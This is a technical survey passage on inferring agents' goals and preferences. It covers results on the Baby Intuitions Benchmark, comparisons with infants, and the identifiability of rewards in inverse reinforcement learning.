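An episode starts with eight familiarisation trials in which the agent behaves consistently, for example by always going to the same one of two objects. A ninth trial follows in two versions, one expected and one unexpected. Gandhi and colleagues took this design from infant research. Psychologists time how long babies look at each ending, because babies tend to look longer at things that surprise them. In a 1998 study by Amanda Woodward, infants repeatedly saw a hand reach for a ball on the left rather than a bear on the right. After the toys changed places, the infants looked longer when the hand reached left for the bear than when it reached right for the ball, although the reach to the left was the more familiar movement.

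This is like swapping the apple and the pear in the corridor. An observer that has only learned "goes left" will then be surprised by the wrong ending.

A program's surprise is its largest prediction error at any step. It gets a pair right if this error is larger for the unexpected ending, so guessing scores 50%. The benchmark tests five abilities, with 1,000 pairs for each. The table splits efficiency into two rows.

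| Task | First eight trials | More surprising ending | Less surprising ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | The agent goes to one of two objects, always in about the same place | After a swap, it goes to the old place | After a swap, it goes to the old object |
| Multi-agent | The agent picks one object over another, in varying places | The same agent picks the other object | A new agent picks the other object |
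| Inaccessible goal | As above | It picks the other object when it could reach both | It picks the other object because walls surround its favourite |
| Efficiency | The agent walks around a wall to an object | The wall moves or disappears, and the agent takes a needlessly long path | The agent takes the short path |
| Efficiency, irrational agent | One agent detours around a wall, and another makes the same detours with no wall there | The first agent makes a pointless detour | The second agent makes a pointless detour |
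| Instrumental action | The agent uses a key to remove a barrier, then goes to an object | It fetches the key when no barrier is in the way | It goes straight to the object |

Programs can first train on 28,000 episodes of four simpler tasks. In one, the agent walks to a single object. In another, it chooses consistently between two objects right next to it. In a third, there is only one object, and a new agent replaces the old one partway through. In the last, the agent uses a key to escape from a barrier around itself, whereas in the test the barrier surrounds the object. To pass the preference test, a program therefore has to combine what it learned about walking with what it learned about choosing. The training episodes contain only expected endings.

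### The argument about privileged information

Gandhi and colleagues left out the standard methods of imitation learning, IRL and reinforcement learning because these methods need "substantial privileged information". Their three reasons rule out less than they seem to.

GAIL, AIRL and guided cost learning can't be used on BIB because they have to run policies of their own, and a program tested on BIB has only the recorded episodes. Maximum entropy IRL can instead plan in a model of the environment, and BIB's dynamics are deterministic and simple enough to write down. Offline IRL could try to estimate those dynamics from the training episodes, which come with files listing the position of everything in every frame. But the training agents are all efficient, so the episodes seldom show what happens after a bad move. Offline IRL would also need a discount factor and a reference reward. These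 are reasons to expect it to do poorly, but Gandhi and colleagues didn't test it.

The benchmark provides no visible reward, which rules out ordinary reinforcement learning but not IRL, since IRL infers the reward. Gandhi and colleagues also ran offline reinforcement learning with a reward they invented: minus the agent's distance from its goal when it was within 20 units, and −100 when it was further away. Calculating this reward requires knowing which object is the goal, and the program was given these rewards for the familiarisation trials. It still scored only 45.7% on preferences, so having a reward was not enough to solve the task.

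**One program for many agents.** Standard IRL fits one agent at a time, while BIB introduces different agents in different episodes. An observer could fit each agent separately, using its eight trials. This would take a lot of computation and require a prior to stop the reward weights from growing without limit, but neither problem makes IRL impossible here. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that meta-IRL was designed to adapt across episodes, but they again object that it needs to sample the environment.

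They kept the restrictions because infants also draw conclusions about agents with little or no chance to interact with their surroundings. That justifies the benchmark's design, but it doesn't show that IRL can't work on it. *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines* (Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues, 2023) goes further, stating that IRL "cannot be used with BIB". By then, a Bayesian model closely related to IRL had nearly solved the benchmark.

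### The baselines and their shortcuts

Gandhi and colleagues tested three main baselines, all modelled on ToMnet. Each condenses the eight familiarisation trials into a short list of numbers, then uses the list to predict the ninth trial. Two are behaviour cloning programs that predict the agent's next move. BC-MLP reads a random sample of steps without regard to order, and BC-RNN reads them in sequence. The third predicts the next frame of the video. The table gives the percentage of pairs each got right and the scores for offline reinforcement learning.

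| Task | BC-MLP | BC-RNN | Video prediction | Offline RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 26.3 | 48.3 | 47.6 | 45.7 |
| Multi-agent | 48.7 | 48.2 | 50.3 | 52.2 |
| Inaccessible goal | 76.9 | 81.6 | 74.0 | 42.8 |
| Efficiency, familiar detour | 94.0 | 92.8 | 99.2 | 90.3 |
| Efficiency, detour of equal duration | 99.1 | 99.1 | 99.9 | 45.1 |
| Efficiency, irrational agent | 73.8 | 56.5 | 50.1 | 43.2 |
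| Instrumental, no barrier | 98.8 | 98.8 | 99.7 | 92.4 |
| Instrumental, harmless barrier | 55.2 | 78.2 | 77.0 | 74.7 |
| Instrumental, blocking barrier | 47.1 | 56.8 | 62.9 | 37.9 |

In about 70% of preference trials, BC-RNN and the video program predicted that the agent would go to the nearer object. This shortcut scores about 50% because BIB balances the distances so that the preferred object isn't consistently nearer or further away. Nothing in training discouraged the shortcut, because when there were two objects, both were next to the agent, so the training examples never showed an agent walking past one object to reach another.

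BC-MLP's 26.3% has a different cause. A score this far below chance means that the program learned the wrong thing from the familiarisation trials. It learned where the agent went rather than which object it went to.

The high scores also need careful interpretation. All three baselines are excellent at finding short paths, but this requires no information about the agent. The video program's score drops to 50.1% when it must judge whether a particular agent is efficient. Similarly, on the instrumental tasks, a program that always predicts that the agent will head straight for the object does very well when there is no barrier and badly when the agent needs the key. On the inaccessible goal task, Stojnić and colleagues suggest that the video program may only have learned that agents go to objects and that walls block them. It would then predict confidently when only one object is reachable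 and less confidently when two are, without having learned the agent's preferences.

Gandhi and colleagues set offline reinforcement learning aside because they judged that it performed much like cloning. Its preference score was similar to cloning's, but on the test in which both paths take the same time, it scored 45.1% and cloning scored 99.1%. Its score for inaccessible goals comes from an older version of the task, so it isn't directly comparable with the other scores.

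### A hierarchical Bayesian solution

The model that nearly solved BIB is called HBToM, short for hierarchically Bayesian theory of mind. Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues (2022), in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*, combined inverse planning with the idea that an agent's tastes and habits carry over from one trial to the next. In outline, the model is

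θ ~ Dirichlet(1, …, 1)

β ~ Inverse-Gamma(1, 1)

goal ~ Categorical(θ)

where ~ means "is drawn from". Each agent has its own θ, the probabilities with which it chooses each object, and its own β, the rationality parameter, here called efficiency. Both stay the same throughout an episode. The agent picks a new goal from θ in each trial, then chooses its actions by the Boltzmann formula. If it can't reach some object, the model removes that object from the list and rescales the other probabilities.

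HBToM avoids the pooling problem because it gives each agent a separate θ. After an agent goes to the apple eight times, HBToM assigns a probability of 0.9 to that agent choosing the apple again, but only 0.5 to a new agent choosing it.

HBToM then measures how much its beliefs change during the ninth trial. If the familiar agent heads for the pear, the pear's probability rises from 0.1 to nearly 1, a change of 0.9. A logistic formula turns the change, x, into a plausibility:

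plausibility = 1 / (1 + exp(11.81x − 5.96))

(The formula in the paper has the opposite sign, which would make surprising events plausible.) With the published weights, the results are as follows:

| Ninth trial | Change in belief about the goal | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar agent goes to the apple | 0.1 | 0.99 |
| New agent goes to the pear | 0.5 | 0.51 |
| Familiar agent goes to the pear | 0.9 | 0.01 |

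The model ranks these endings as the benchmark requires. If walls surround the apple, the pear is the only goal left, so going there causes no surprise. HBToM calculates a similar plausibility from the change in its estimate of β. A detour changes that estimate a lot after eight efficient runs but little after eight pointless detours, because the estimate already reflects an inefficient agent. A third plausibility covers steps that the model can't explain well in any way, and the overall plausibility is the product of all three.

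HBToM scored 99.7% on preferences, 99.2% on multiple agents and 96.6% on irrational agents. It scored 94.9% at judging simple detours, slightly below the video program's 99.2%. HBToM never sampled the environment. It got the Q-values by using its own model of the grid to search for the most efficient route to each goal from the states the agent visited and their neighbours.

The researchers gave HBToM a lot of information that the baselines didn't have:

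- Symbolic states. It read the identity and position of every agent and object from BIB's data files, without noise.
- Hand-written dynamics. The researchers specified how agents move, pick things up and use keys, with a cost of 1 for a straight step and √2 for a diagonal one. They also tidied the data by smoothing zigzags and making barriers disappear at once.
- A behavioural model. It assumed that goals are objects, that agents give up on unreachable ones, and that β takes one of five values between 0.2 and 0.8.
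- Examples of surprising behaviour. The researchers tuned the weights for goals and efficiency on 220 synthetic episodes similar to the test episodes, and set the remaining weights by hand. They didn't use BIB's own training episodes because those contain no implausible endings.

The last item, the tailored measure of surprise, is the most questionable. Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling (2024), in *Neural Reasoning about Agents’ Goals, Preferences, and Actions*, decline to compare their model with HBToM partly because of it. Tuning a few weights probably can't account for the whole gap of about 50 percentage points on preferences, since the beliefs going into the formula already differ between the endings. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues did not test what each measure of surprise contributes, leaving that to later work, so the size of the tuning's effect is unknown.

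### Later learned models

Two later neural networks improved on the baselines, each on different tasks. Hein and Diepold (2023), in *Comparing Intuitions about Agents’ Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants*, trained a video transformer, a network that learns which parts of earlier frames to attend to. Its only input was video. Bortoletto and colleagues' network, IRENE, received a graph of each frame, built from the data files. The graph identifies the agent and records the spatial relations among objects and walls.

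| Task | HBToM | Video transformer | IRENE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 99.7 | 80.8 | 48.5 |
| Multi-agent | 99.2 | 49.2 | 74.9 |
| Inaccessible goal | 99.7 | 85.5 | 85.8 |
| Efficiency, familiar detour | 94.9 | 97.5 | 98.1 |
| Efficiency, detour of equal duration | 97.2 | 99.7 | 100.0 |
| Efficiency, irrational agent | 96.6 | 34.1 | 85.7 |
| Instrumental, no barrier | 98.8 | 97.9 | 78.4 |
| Instrumental, harmless barrier | 97.0 | 91.9 | 52.4 |
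| Instrumental, blocking barrier | 99.7 | 64.2 | 83.5 |

The transformer learned that agents go to objects, but not that different agents prefer different objects. When Hein and Diepold had it draw the next frame, it sometimes drew the familiar agent in place of the new one. It also relied on quirks of the training episodes. In training, the key had always been next to the agent. In 47% of instrumental trials, the transformer gave some probability to the agent's first step landing on the key, even though the key was usually far away. It also often predicted that the barrier would vanish towards the end of a trial, whether or not anyone had used the key.

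IRENE's multi-agent score is harder to interpret. Bortoletto and colleagues conclude that the network ties preferences to particular agents, but a version that was given only relations between neighbouring things scored 98.2% on this task while staying at chance on preferences and falling to 31.7% on familiar detours. That version may have responded differently only because an agent was unfamiliar, which is enough to pass if the difference is in the right direction.

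They also found that leaving the key-and-barrier task out of training raised IRENE's average instrumental score from 71.5% to 80.4%. A network that has not been trained on barriers ignores them, which works in two of the three versions of the test.

### What built-in structure contributed

HBToM and the baselines differed in many ways besides built-in knowledge of goals, so HBToM's lead doesn't by itself show that such knowledge beats learning.

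| Program | What it received | What the researchers built in | Examples it learned from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning baselines | Video frames and the agent's moves | No explicit goals or planning | BIB's training episodes |
| Video transformer | Video frames | No explicit goals or planning | BIB's training episodes |
| IRENE | Graphs from the data files and the agent's moves | Which shape is the agent, spatial relations | BIB's training episodes |
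| HBToM | Symbolic states from the data files | Dynamics, planning, object goals, lasting preferences and efficiency | 220 synthetic episodes with both kinds of ending |

IRENE comes closest to a fair comparison with HBToM because it took much the same files as input. But it scored at chance on the preference task, so clean symbolic input isn't enough for that task. The video transformer scored 80.8% on it from pixels alone, so a model can get most of those pairs right without a built-in concept of goals. Only HBToM did well on every task.

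HBToM's assumptions also match the benchmark closely. It has a rule for unreachable objects and an efficiency parameter, and the benchmark has tasks about unreachable objects and inefficient agents. The result shows that these assumptions are sufficient, and that an observer who knows the dynamics can compute plans instead of sampling. It doesn't rule out that a network could learn the same things from more varied episodes, or show that HBToM would work without being given the dynamics. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that a version that infers the symbolic states from 3D scenes performed similarly on a related dataset, but they don't give its scores. Visual perception is an obstacle for the learned programs. The video baseline's score on familiar detours fell from 99.2% to 66.3% when it watched the same kind of scene in 3D.

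### Infants on the same tasks

BIB takes its standard of success from infants, but Gandhi and colleagues hadn't yet tested any infants on it. Stojnić and colleagues later showed the animations to 11-month-olds over video calls. In their first experiment, 26 infants did one or both of two tasks. In the second, 58 infants did at least one of six tasks (counting the irrational-agent task separately), and 32 of them did all six.

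The infants looked longer when an agent went to a new object in the old place (p = 0.049) and when an efficient agent took a needless detour (p = 0.008). Both results also appeared in the first experiment. On the other four tasks, the infants showed no clear difference. With multiple agents, they tended to look longer at the ending that was supposed to be unsurprising, perhaps because it was the only one with a new agent.

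These null results mean that a high score on all of BIB is not the same as performing like an infant. HBToM's 96.6% on irrational agents counts as a success, although the infants gave no clear sign of distinguishing irrational agents from rational ones. Hein and Diepold argue that their transformer's "wrong" answers on these trials are closer to what infants expect, which is that every agent will be efficient in a new place. The evidence that infants expect this is also weak, because the relevant difference was not significant (p = 0.119). The null results don't show that infants lack the abilities, since earlier studies with simpler or more familiar displays had found most of these abilities in infants. Stojnić and colleagues suggest, for example, that the infants may not have understood what the key did.

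Stojnić and colleagues also measured how far each program's pattern of surprise was from the infants', with 0 as a perfect match. The video program scored 0.297, BC-RNN 0.319 and BC-MLP 0.492. A hypothetical observer that was never surprised scored 0.143, closer to the infants than any program.

### AGENT and vision-language models

*AGENT* (2021) is a similar benchmark that covers preferences, efficiency, hidden obstacles, and trade-offs between cost and reward. Its creators checked the tasks against human ratings. A Bayesian model called BIPaCK beat a network based on ToMnet, especially when the test scenes differed most from training. Like HBToM, BIPaCK had an advantage, in this case an accurate reconstruction of the 3D scene and a built-in physics model. Gandhi and colleagues report that behaviour cloning does better on AGENT than on BIB, probably because AGENT's training and test scenes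 are more alike. Bortoletto and colleagues wanted to test IRENE on AGENT, but found no public code and couldn't reproduce the benchmark from the paper.

Researchers have since tested large vision-language models on related abilities. Schulze Buschoff, Akata and Bethge (2025) found that the models interpreted images well but fell short of people in judging what others prefer. A goal inference test described in *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) is closer to everyday passive observation. It uses 3,477 recordings from 348 people, with video, sound and digital context from the point of view of the person wearing the recording device, and the task is to identify what that person wants. People chose the right answer 93% of the time and the best model 84%.

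A wrong answer on a task like this can come from misreading the scene or from misjudging the agent. *BabyVision* (2026) found a substantial gap between models and people on 388 questions about basic visual skills, such as tracking and spatial perception, that don't require inferring what an agent wants. *BabyReasoningBench* (2026) notes that most of its infant-style reasoning tasks, including ones about other minds, are trivial for frontier models when presented as text. Giving a model the same BIB episode once as video and once as a list of positions would help separate the two kinds of error.

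## Different goals that produce the same behaviour

In BIB, an agent's goal is always an object on the grid, so the observer has few candidates to choose from. An observer who allows for any reward function has a harder problem. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that if an agent keeps visiting every state and trying every action, the observer can learn both the agent's policy and the dynamics exactly from a long enough record. Even if the observer also has the right behavioural model, many reward functions fit that record perfectly.

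### Potential-based shaping

Suppose an apple-seeker in the corridor loses 1 for each step and doesn't discount. If its reward function also adds 10 whenever it enters cell 5 and subtracts 10 whenever it leaves, a run that never reaches cell 5 has the same total as before. A run that enters cell 5 has to leave it to get to the apple, so the added and subtracted rewards cancel out. Walking straight from cell 3 to the apple still totals −3, and visiting cell 5 on the way still totals −7.

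The action values show why the agent has no reason to behave differently:

| Step | Value before the change | Value after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Left from cell 4 | −4 | −4 |
| Right from cell 4 | −6 | −6 |
| Left from cell 5 | −5 | −15 |
| Right from cell 5 | −7 | −17 |

In cell 5 both values fall by 10, so the gap between them is still 2. A Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 1 therefore steps left from there with probability 0.88 under either reward function. But the immediate reward for stepping from cell 4 into cell 5 rises from −1 to 9, so someone who took the new reward function as a list of what the agent likes would think it strongly liked cell 5.

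This is an example of potential-based shaping. Give each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and change the reward for each transition to

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the corridor, γ is 1 and the potential is 10 in cell 5 and 0 elsewhere. The first step of any run adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) to the total. The second step, after discounting, adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), so the two terms in Φ(s₁) cancel. The same thing happens at every later step, and after T steps all that remains is

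γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The first term is zero if the run ends in a state with zero potential, and it shrinks to zero if the run never ends and the agent discounts future rewards. The second term depends only on the starting state, which the agent can't change. Every policy therefore gains or loses the same amount. A bonus reward for entering a cell where runs can end is different, because no later step would cancel it.

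Ng and colleagues introduced potential-based reward shaping in 1999 and proved that it preserves the optimal policies under any dynamics. AIRL relies on the same idea, since the part of the reward it discards, γh(s′) − h(s), is a shaping term.

Cao and colleagues count how much freedom the observer has left. If both actions are possible in all seven cells of the corridor, a reward function r(s, a) consists of 14 numbers. The policy supplies only seven, because the probabilities of left and right in each cell add up to 1. That leaves seven numbers free, one for each cell. The observer can pick any value v(s) for every state, and exactly one reward function then produces both those values and the observed policy:

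r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′) | s, a]

This version assumes a maximum causal entropy agent whose preference for random choice has weight 1. Setting every v(s) to zero gives the reward log π(a | s), which only restates the policy. Fixing the reward of a reference action is another way to choose v.

### What each behavioural model leaves open

Besides shaping, ambiguity also arises when the reward depends on where an action leads, because the agent's choices then reflect only the average reward over the possible next states. An observer can raise the reward for one outcome and lower it for another without affecting behaviour, as long as the average stays the same. Transitions that never happen can have any reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this S′-redistribution. They work out exactly which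 reward functions an observer who knows the whole policy can't tell apart under each of the usual behavioural models.

| How the agent behaves | Rewards the observer can't tell apart | Can the observer rank every policy in this environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational | Those that differ by shaping and redistribution | Yes |
| Maximum causal entropy | The same | Yes |
| Optimal, sometimes taking each of the best actions | Those with the same best actions in every state | Not in general |
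| Optimal, but leaving out some equally good actions | More still | No, and it may not find all the best policies either |

A noisy agent reveals more about its goals than a perfect one. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between an apple, a pear and a plum, which are worth 2, 1 and 0 to it. A perfect agent always takes the apple, so the observer never learns how it ranks the other two. A Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 1 takes the apple 67% of the time, the pear 24% and the plum 9%, so the observer can infer the whole ranking from these frequencies if they have the right model of the agent's mistakes.

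Under the two noisy models, the remaining ambiguity does not affect predictions in the same environment, because every reward function that fits the behaviour ranks all the policies there in the same way. An observer can use the reward function that gives 10 for entering cell 5 to predict correctly what the apple-seeker will do tomorrow in the same corridor.

### When the environment changes

Suppose the observer has stored the corridor reward in a table by cell and action, as many IRL methods do. Pressing "right" in cell 4 earns 9 in the table, because it used to lead to cell 5. Then someone reverses the controls, so that "right" in cell 4 leads to cell 3. An agent that maximised the stored reward would move back and forth between cells 4 and 3 forever, gaining 9 each time it pressed "right" in cell 4 and losing 1 each time it pressed "left" to return, whereas the real apple-seeker would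 walk to the apple.

This doesn't contradict the 1999 theorem, which requires the agent to get the reward for entering cell 5 whichever button it presses. The old record can't show that the reward should work this way. It contains no move from cell 4 to cell 3 by pressing "right", so any reward for that move fits the record.

Skalse and Abate give an example where every transition does happen. An agent lives on a slippery grid whose edges wrap around. If it tries to go right, it moves straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability, and the other directions work the same way. Consider these two reward functions:

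| Move | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Straight right | 1 | −1 |
| Diagonally right | 1 | 2 |
| Straight left | −1 | 1 |
| Diagonally left | −1 | −2 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |

On the slippery grid, trying to go right earns 1 on average under both reward functions, trying to go left earns −1, and trying to go up or down earns 0. The two reward functions therefore produce identical behaviour. If the grid stops being slippery, so that the agent always moves in the direction it chooses, it goes right under reward A and left under reward B.

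A reward that fits an agent's behaviour can also produce different behaviour in a robot with a different discount factor. If the agent doesn't discount, a reward of 100 for entering cell 5 and a penalty of 100 for leaving fit the record as well as a reward and penalty of 10. Suppose the observer gives the larger values to a robot that discounts at 0.9. With the penalty of 1 per step included, the robot gets 99 for entering cell 5 and loses 101 one step later, which discounting reduces to 90.9. It gains 8.1 on each round trip between cells 4 and 5, so it will never go to the apple.

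Skalse and Abate prove that if the dynamics differ in even one state, or the discount factor differs at all in an environment where actions matter, some reward function that fits the record perfectly is as wrong as their measure allows in the new environment. These are worst cases, and an observer who rules out strange reward functions in advance may do much better. AIRL, for example, restricted the reward to depend only on the state, and the reward it learned still worked when the maze changed. But this success depends on an assumption that the original record can't confirm.

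### Records from several environments

The observer can reduce the ambiguity with a record of the same agent, or of agents with the same reward function, in a second environment. In the reversed corridor, an agent that earned 9 for pressing "right" in cell 4 would still press "right" there. If the record shows the agent walking to the apple instead, the observer can reject that reward function.

Cao and colleagues prove that two environments can be enough to fix the reward up to a constant, provided that their dynamics differ in the right way or the agents in them have different discount factors. Their condition is hard to check directly. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn it into a calculation. For each action a, the observer puts two tables side by side,

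I − γ₁P¹ₐ and I − γ₂P²ₐ

where P¹ₐ and P²ₐ give the probabilities of moving between states in the first and second environments. It then stacks the results for all the actions into one large matrix. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the rank of this matrix, which is the number of independent columns, equals 2|S| − 1.

Suppose the corridor's runs never end, the agent discounts future rewards, and walking into an end wall leaves it where it is. For the normal and reversed corridors together, the matrix has 14 columns and a rank of 13, which is enough to identify the reward function up to an added constant. Observing two agents with the same reward function but different discount factors would also be enough, even if both walked the normal corridor.

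*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains the failures in terms of reward shaping. If some shaping of the true reward in the first environment and some shaping of it in the second produce the same altered reward function, that function fits the behaviour recorded in both environments, so the observer can't identify the true reward.

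Suppose the state includes the weather, which the agent can't affect. Rolland and colleagues prove that observing the agent in any number of environments then can't identify its reward, even if the weather follows different patterns in each. An agent that enjoys sunshine may behave exactly like one that is indifferent to it, because neither can change the weather. The difference would show only in an environment where the agent could travel to somewhere sunny. Variables like this are common in economics, where they include customer demand and stock market movements.

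Rolland and colleagues also give a condition under which any reward function that fits the behaviour in two environments leads to an optimal policy in a particular third one, even if the observer can't identify the true reward. Assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features also helps, because it leaves fewer unknowns. In practice, the observer has to estimate the dynamics, and tiny errors can change a matrix's rank, so Rolland and colleagues provide a separate test for estimated dynamics.

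### Variation the observer causes and variation it finds

The rank condition is the same whoever changed the environment. But an observer who can choose the changes can learn much faster.

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) divides the ambiguity into two kinds. Representational ambiguity comes from the way we write rewards down. If the reward depends only on the state, multiplying it by a positive number or adding the same constant everywhere leaves the optimal behaviour unchanged in every environment. No experiment can remove this ambiguity, but it doesn't need to be removed because it never affects behaviour. Experimental ambiguity arises when two reward functions fit the behaviour in the environments observed so far but would lead to different behaviour elsewhere.

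An observer that can set up any dynamics can remove all the experimental ambiguity with a number of experiments that grows only logarithmically. If it has to choose from a limited set of environments, it can repeatedly pick the one that is expected to reveal the most, which is close to optimal. A reward of zero everywhere still fits any behaviour, as it does with a single environment.

Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how a well-designed experiment can narrow down an agent's rewards. The observer sets the reward of one reference state to 0. In every other state, the agent can either stay or move permanently to the reference state. The observer then adds a known bonus or penalty to each state's reward. If the agent stays, the sum must be at least zero, and if it leaves, the sum must be zero or less. Each demonstration therefore halves the range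 of possible rewards for each state, as in a guessing game where the answers are "higher" and "lower". If rewards lie between −1 and 1, seven demonstrations are enough to find each one to within 0.01. The number of demonstrations needed doesn't depend on the number of states, because each demonstration shows the agent's choice in all of them.

Amin and colleagues also consider tasks that come from outside. The observer proposes a policy for each new task, and the person whose reward it is trying to learn demonstrates a better one only if the proposal falls short by more than ε. In general the observer can't identify the reward this way, because it might face the same task every time. It can still limit its mistakes. Their algorithm keeps a set of possible rewards, acts on the one at the centre, and discards part of the set after each mistake. The total number of mistakes grows at most as

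d² log(d/ε)

where d is one less than the number of states, or the number of features if the reward is a weighted sum of them. Familiar tasks teach the observer little, but it already handles them well, and when it fails at an unfamiliar one it learns something about the reward.

A passive observer has no such control, but someone else may have already run the experiment. The designers of BIB swapped the objects, for example, and a program can use the recorded result as well as if it had arranged the swap itself. Variation that nobody arranged is less reliable because it may be too small, like the changes in Denmark's car tax, or may affect the wrong thing.

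Agents' environments may also differ for reasons connected with what the agents want. Suppose people who love apples tend to live near orchards. People near orchards eat many apples and people far away eat few, so an observer who assumes that everyone has the same tastes will conclude that walking to an apple is very unpleasant. If the observer had decided at random who lived near an orchard, different tastes would be a much less likely explanation for the difference in apple eating. All the results on several environments assume that the reward function stays the same across them, and an observer who didn't cause the variation has to justify that assumption separately.

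### Which actions the observer can rule out

An observer may care less about an agent's reward function than about what the agent will do in new conditions. Bellot and colleagues assume the observer already knows the agent's utility, and calculate when a record of the agent's behaviour is enough to rule out an action in those conditions.

They assume that the agent is "grounded" in its training environment, meaning that its beliefs about the effects of each decision match what happens there. This is reasonable for an agent that learned by trial and error in that environment. The assumption doesn't cover the agent's beliefs about what would happen elsewhere.

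In the medical example from the first section, the AI must choose between two treatments, 0 and 1, for patients whose blood pressure a second drug has fixed at a certain level. In the training data, 40% of patients already had that level. Treatment 1 worked for all of them and treatment 0 for half. Treatment 1 may still not be the better choice, because patients who have this blood pressure naturally may differ from patients who have it only because of a drug, and the AI could believe almost anything about the other 60%.

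| Treatment | Successes with this blood pressure, as a share of all patients | Lowest success rate the AI could expect with the drug | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 80% |
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 100% |

The lowest figures hold if the treatment would fail for everyone in the other 60%, and the highest hold if it would work for all of them. The AI could therefore believe that treatment 1 is up to 40 percentage points worse than treatment 0, or up to 80 points better. The ranges overlap, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

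With no other information about the patient, the observer can rule out a decision d* if there is some other decision d for which

P(success and z | d) > P(success and z | d*) + 1 − P(z | d*)

where z is the new condition, here the fixed blood pressure. The left side is the worst the AI could expect from d, and the right side is the best it could expect from d*. If the success rates stayed at 100% and 50%, the observer could rule out treatment 0 once more than two-thirds of the original patients had this blood pressure.

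The limits depend on what the observer knows. If the agent is also grounded in other environments, where someone has experimented with some of the same variables, the ranges get narrower. Knowing what causes what can also narrow them. But if the observer knows only that the agent expects something about blood pressure to change, and not how, it can't rule out anything.

The observer can infer even less when the AI's utility is hidden. Suppose the AI is pursuing its own idea of health, which agrees with the recorded measure at least 90% of the time when that measure shows success. The AI could then think treatment 1 is worse by up to 64 percentage points, compared with 40 when the utility is known. If the observer knows nothing about how the AI's idea of health relates to the recorded measure, it can't infer anything about the AI's choices from the record.

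Bellot and colleagues also ask whether an observer could tell if an AI means to be fair. They call a decision fair if the AI expects that the person affected would have got the same result had they belonged to a different group. Any behaviour is consistent with an AI that believes it is being fair in this sense, so an observer can never prove from behaviour alone that the AI did not mean to be fair.

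These limits are pessimistic by design, because they allow for every internal model that fits the data, however odd. They are most useful when an observer needs a guarantee that an agent won't take some dangerous action. For everyday predictions, most observers would accept some assumptions about which models are plausible.

An observer who knows the agent's utility can learn much more by experimenting. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, explains a theorem by Richens and Everitt with another medical example. Treatment A works only on patients with a hidden condition, and treatment B works only on those without it. The observer sets how common the condition is, tells the agent, and watches for when it switches treatments. If the agent switches to A once 25% of patients have the condition, it must think that A is three times as effective in patients with the condition as B is in those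 without it. By repeating this with many different changes, the observer can reconstruct the causal model that the agent's choices imply. The reconstruction is exact if the agent always chooses optimally and approximate if it nearly does.

The theorem covers only decisions that don't affect the environment. It also starts from a known goal and infers an unknown model of the world, whereas IRL usually starts from known dynamics and infers an unknown goal. Levine notes that recovering both the goal and the model from behaviour requires further assumptions.

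### Goals for any process

An observer who is free to choose both the agent's goal and its beliefs can explain any behaviour. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove a version of this in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. The title refers to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that an observer chooses to treat something as if it had goals and beliefs in order to explain it.

In one approach, an observer knows how a system would respond to any sequence of inputs but assumes nothing about its real surroundings. The observer explains the system by describing an imaginary environment with a signal for success. The explanation is acceptable if the system's behaviour gives it the best possible chance of succeeding at least once in that environment. The imaginary environment therefore describes both the goal and the beliefs that the observer attributes to the system.

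McGregor and colleagues show that every system has at least one acceptable explanation, although it may be trivial. For example, an explanation in which success is impossible makes every behaviour equally good. They also show that a system has an explanation that makes its actual behaviour the only best one exactly when it never acts at random. The observer can explain such a system by saying it believes that doing anything else would make success impossible. This explanation fits a ball rolling down a slope as well as it fits a person walking to an apple. The framework treats random behaviour as a mixture of definite behaviours, each of which would be just as good.

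So finding some goal that fits a system's behaviour isn't evidence that the system is an agent. The revealed preference test that economists apply to shoppers is more informative because a shopper can fail it.

An observer can also misread an agent's beliefs from its behaviour. Suppose an agent needs to succeed only once and has just made an attempt that had a 90% chance of working, but it can't see the result. Its next action matters only if the attempt failed, so it should act as if the attempt failed. An observer who saw only that action could reasonably conclude that the agent believes its attempt failed, although the agent may think it very probably succeeded.

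McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't show which acceptable explanation is the most natural or useful, and suspect that limits on an agent's memory and reasoning may help to decide. The explanation that works for every predictable system only restates the behaviour, as does the reward log π(a | s). The claim that an agent wants the apple and knows where it is is easier to prove wrong, because the agent might still walk left after someone swaps the fruit.

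## Choosing a model of the agent's errors and checking the result

The ambiguity described so far remains even when the observer knows exactly how the agent turns wants into actions. Usually the observer has to guess that too. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that an observer can't use behaviour alone to separate what an agent wants from how well the agent pursues it.

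Suppose an agent steps left from cell 3 of the corridor 88% of the time. Both an apple-seeker with β = 1 and a pear-seeker with β = −1 would do this. The negative β makes the pear-seeker favour steps that take it further from the pear. For the pear-seeker, stepping left has value −5 and stepping right has value −3. Multiplying these values by −1 and taking exponentials gives exp(5) and exp(3), so the probability of stepping left is exp(5) / (exp(5) + exp(3)), or about 0.88. The table adds two more explanations.

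| What the agent wants | How it chooses | Steps left from cell 3 | Steps left after the fruits swap places |
|---|---|---|---|
| The apple | Boltzmann, β = 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| The pear | Boltzmann, β = −1 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Nothing | Steps left 88% of the time, whatever it wants | 0.88 | 0.88 |
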